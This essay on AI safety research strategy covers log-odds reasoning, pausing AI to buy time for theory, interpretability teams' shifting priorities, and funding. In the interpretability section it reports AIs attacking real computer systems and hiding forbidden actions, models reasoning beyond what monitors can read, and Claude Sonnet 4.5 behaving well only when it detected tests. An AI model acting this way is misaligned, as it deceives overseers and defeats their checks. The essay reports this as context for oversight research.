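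Christiano called maximising log odds a more robust way to take advantage of lucky breaks. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity's prospects are as bad as they seem, with a 1% chance of survival, and a 10% chance that people have been too gloomy and the true figure is 50%. A project that adds 0.1 in log odds in either case raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.34 percentage points. Almost three-quarters of that gain comes from the less likely case, so the researcher benefits from good luck without having to predict what form it will take. A project that helps only if a particular assumption is true, when that assumption has a 2% chance of being true, would have to add 17 percentage points in that case to do as well.

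Christiano's research concentrates on situations where almost everything goes wrong. But he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier situations, and that several different approaches could each be enough. He therefore avoids the mistake he warns about, which is relying entirely on one approach.

The LessWrong post *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal of maximising log odds but objects on practical grounds to "dying with dignity" as a mindset, which its author finds depressing and demotivating. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The player knows which cards are in the deck, so it can make sense to play as if one of them is coming. Nobody has a comparable list of possibilities for AI, so planning around one particular piece of luck is much riskier.

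Log odds also give a reason to doubt that a doomed world has nothing to lose. A reckless project that cuts the chance of survival from 1% to 0.5% lowers it by only half a percentage point, but in log odds this is as bad as a fall from 50% to 33%. If the pessimist has underestimated the starting chance, the loss could really be that large. Yudkowsky thought desperate schemes were usually harmful because the people who invent them dismiss every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He also thought such schemes take resources from people trying to improve the odds in the world as it is. Both objections apply to a badly planned pivotal act.

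### Buying time for theory

Suppose a theory programme needs twenty years and has a 20% chance of success if it gets them. If there is a 5% chance that dangerous AI takes longer than that to arrive, the programme has a 1% chance of succeeding in time (20% × 5%). If a halt raises that 5% to 30%, the programme's chance rises to 6%, so it is worth six times as much.

These numbers are only an illustration, but many people in the field expect AGI in less than twenty years. In the February survey, every respondent gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2045. A twenty-year programme begun at the time of the survey would finish in 2046.

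A halt is also worth more if somebody uses the time. Suppose a funder has ten units of effort to divide. Each unit put into theory adds 2 percentage points to the chance that the theory succeeds given enough time, and each unit put into a halt adds 2.5 points to the chance of getting twenty years, which starts at 5%.

| Units on theory | Units on a halt | Theory succeeds, given time | Twenty years available | Theory succeeds in time |
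|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 12% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 8 | 4% | 25% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The mixture does best because the two chances multiply. The example understates the value of the halt, which has other uses, such as giving people time to develop human intelligence enhancement. It also assumes that each unit of effort achieves as much as the one before. A campaign for an international agreement may achieve almost nothing until it is large enough to win over the main governments. If so, a small effort would be wasted.

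Theory and campaigning compete more for money than for people, because a donor can easily move funds from one to the other, but a good logician may be a poor lobbyist. The people they compete for most are the few who could lead either kind of work. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, can't spend the same year on both mathematics and persuading the public.

A short delay in AI development would help short research projects more than long ones. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) discusses a September 2026 essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing AI development. Two extra years would do little for a programme that needs twenty, but could be enough to finish work that needs eighteen months.

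### Two interpretability teams change course

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have recently had to choose between ambitious and incremental work. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December 2026, that the team now focuses much more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

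Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and Anthropic increasingly needed help with the models it already had. People often check an AI by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AIs had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

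The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A better monitor could catch a dangerous AI directly, without a long chain of consequences in between. It therefore isn't an example of the drift that Arbital describes, though it wouldn't be pivotal on Arbital's definition either. But a monitor that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. If researchers had pursued a full explanation instead, people might have known when to expect that failure.

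Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses an example from Anthropic to show what researchers can achieve with only a partial understanding of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with detecting a test. When they subtracted that pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of prompts and still understood very little about how the model worked.

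The team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to separate a network's activity into distinct concepts. It measured progress by how accurately the tools could reconstruct that activity. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what a better score was good for. The team learned far more from testing the tools on practical tasks. They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

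The team now gives each project a larger goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and a "proxy task" that can quickly show whether the research is making progress. It limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for such a task. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, but argues that quick feedback would speed up research even if AGI were twenty years away.

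This could easily bring back the problem Arbital warned about, because researchers might choose tasks they know they can complete. To guard against this, the team asks whether success on the task would really convince them that they had made progress towards the larger goal. This test is less strict than asking whether a project is pivotal, since it rules out the paper on factory accidents but allows a project that makes only a small contribution. The team also warns that researchers can do well on a proxy without making progress on the goal it stands for. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when an AI writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every AI that lies without writing this.

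A critic on the EA Forum thought the new approach would harm the search for understanding. If interpretability tools have to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep the tools that score best and may abandon the ones that would have taught them the most. Theory has the same problem, since logical induction would have failed almost any practical test in 2016.

The teams may also have changed course just as the ambitious project was becoming more feasible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable. In preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the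 positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these sides had one main function and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing how the neurons together produce a decision. But if the hypothesis is right, a full explanation is more achievable than people believed, and fewer researchers are now looking for one. Google DeepMind's team called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and didn't want everyone to stop, which means some researchers have to continue the work.

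### Fit, neglect and harm

Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to choose problems according to their comparative advantage. Its members are good at working with model internals and investigating strange behaviour, so they look for safety problems that need those skills. Personal fit can outweigh large differences in value between fields. Someone who is ten times as productive in interpretability as in policy should switch only if policy work is more than ten times as valuable.

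How neglected a field is can matter as much. Suppose the value of a field's research grows with the logarithm of its funding, so each doubling adds the same value. An extra $1 million is then worth about 160 times as much to a field with $2 million as to a field with $400 million. The larger field would have to be about 160 times as important for the money to do as much good there. Still, some fields are small because people have tried them and found that nothing works.

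Corrigibility research seems underfunded. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, and has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025. Corrigibility research has other sources of support, but the gap is striking because a limited pivotal act would depend on corrigibility.

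Ambitious projects can also do harm, so their expected value may be negative even if success would be very valuable. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of raising humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points and a 20% chance of lowering it by six. On average, the project lowers the chance of survival by 0.2 points, so a modest project that raises it by 0.1 is better. A funder who asks only whether success would be pivotal will approve the ambitious project and reject the modest one.

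The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, now consults a panel of nine outside organisations about this kind of risk. It asked them for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants where people disagree about whether the good outweighs the harm. The panel can't veto grants, so an enthusiastic funder can still go ahead.

### What experts and funders choose

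Technical specialists lean towards work that gives results soon. In 2025, 53 of them rated 105 research areas for importance and tractability in *Expert Survey*. The areas they rated most promising centred on monitoring and early warning of AI risks, including tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents. Tractability ratings favour problems that people already know how to approach. The ratings also don't show where one more researcher would help most, because that depends on how many already work in each area.

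Attendees of the February 2026 summit leaned towards institutional work. The survey let them pick up to three of fourteen fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, though respondents may well have thought it important but already better resourced. They were also a selected group, and one critic thought the invitations and reading list had favoured views already common among the organisers. Still, their priorities are close to MIRI's, although most respondents were far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

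Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing misaligned AI from taking over, while those who expected it later wanted fewer. Attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talented people was holding AI safety back more than a shortage of money. They disagreed about whether using AI to do alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

Funders are supporting both kinds of work. Tallinn's priorities include many restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, certification of data centres and off-switches. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that start inspecting one another. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to help people found AI safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Yudkowsky and Soares are among fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, another new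 scheme, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. As of 1 November it had not published the results, so outsiders could not tell how the two men's pessimism had affected its choices.

The largest recent effort to fund theory is the Alignment Project, run by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The project has raised £27 million in total and has announced its first 60 grants. It supports work in fields including computational complexity, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support research that would matter even if today's main methods don't scale as expected. OpenAI thinks outside researchers are often better placed to do this, while companies have an advantage in work that needs powerful models and a lot of computing power.

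This division of labour is sensible because a company that releases a new model every few months will always have urgent problems to fix. It also means that long-term theory depends on governments and donors who are willing to wait.

Many of those donors may soon be people who got rich from AI. In September 2026 the technology news site TNW discussed an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. Giving away 10% of that in a year would come to about $37 billion. But much of this wealth depends on what AI companies are worth, so TNW warned that independent scrutiny of AI would come to depend on the success of the companies it scrutinises. Falls in AI share prices are also a bigger risk for a twenty-year programme than for an eighteen-month project, which can often collect its whole budget before it starts.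 A campaign for a halt would probably reduce its own donors' wealth if it succeeded.
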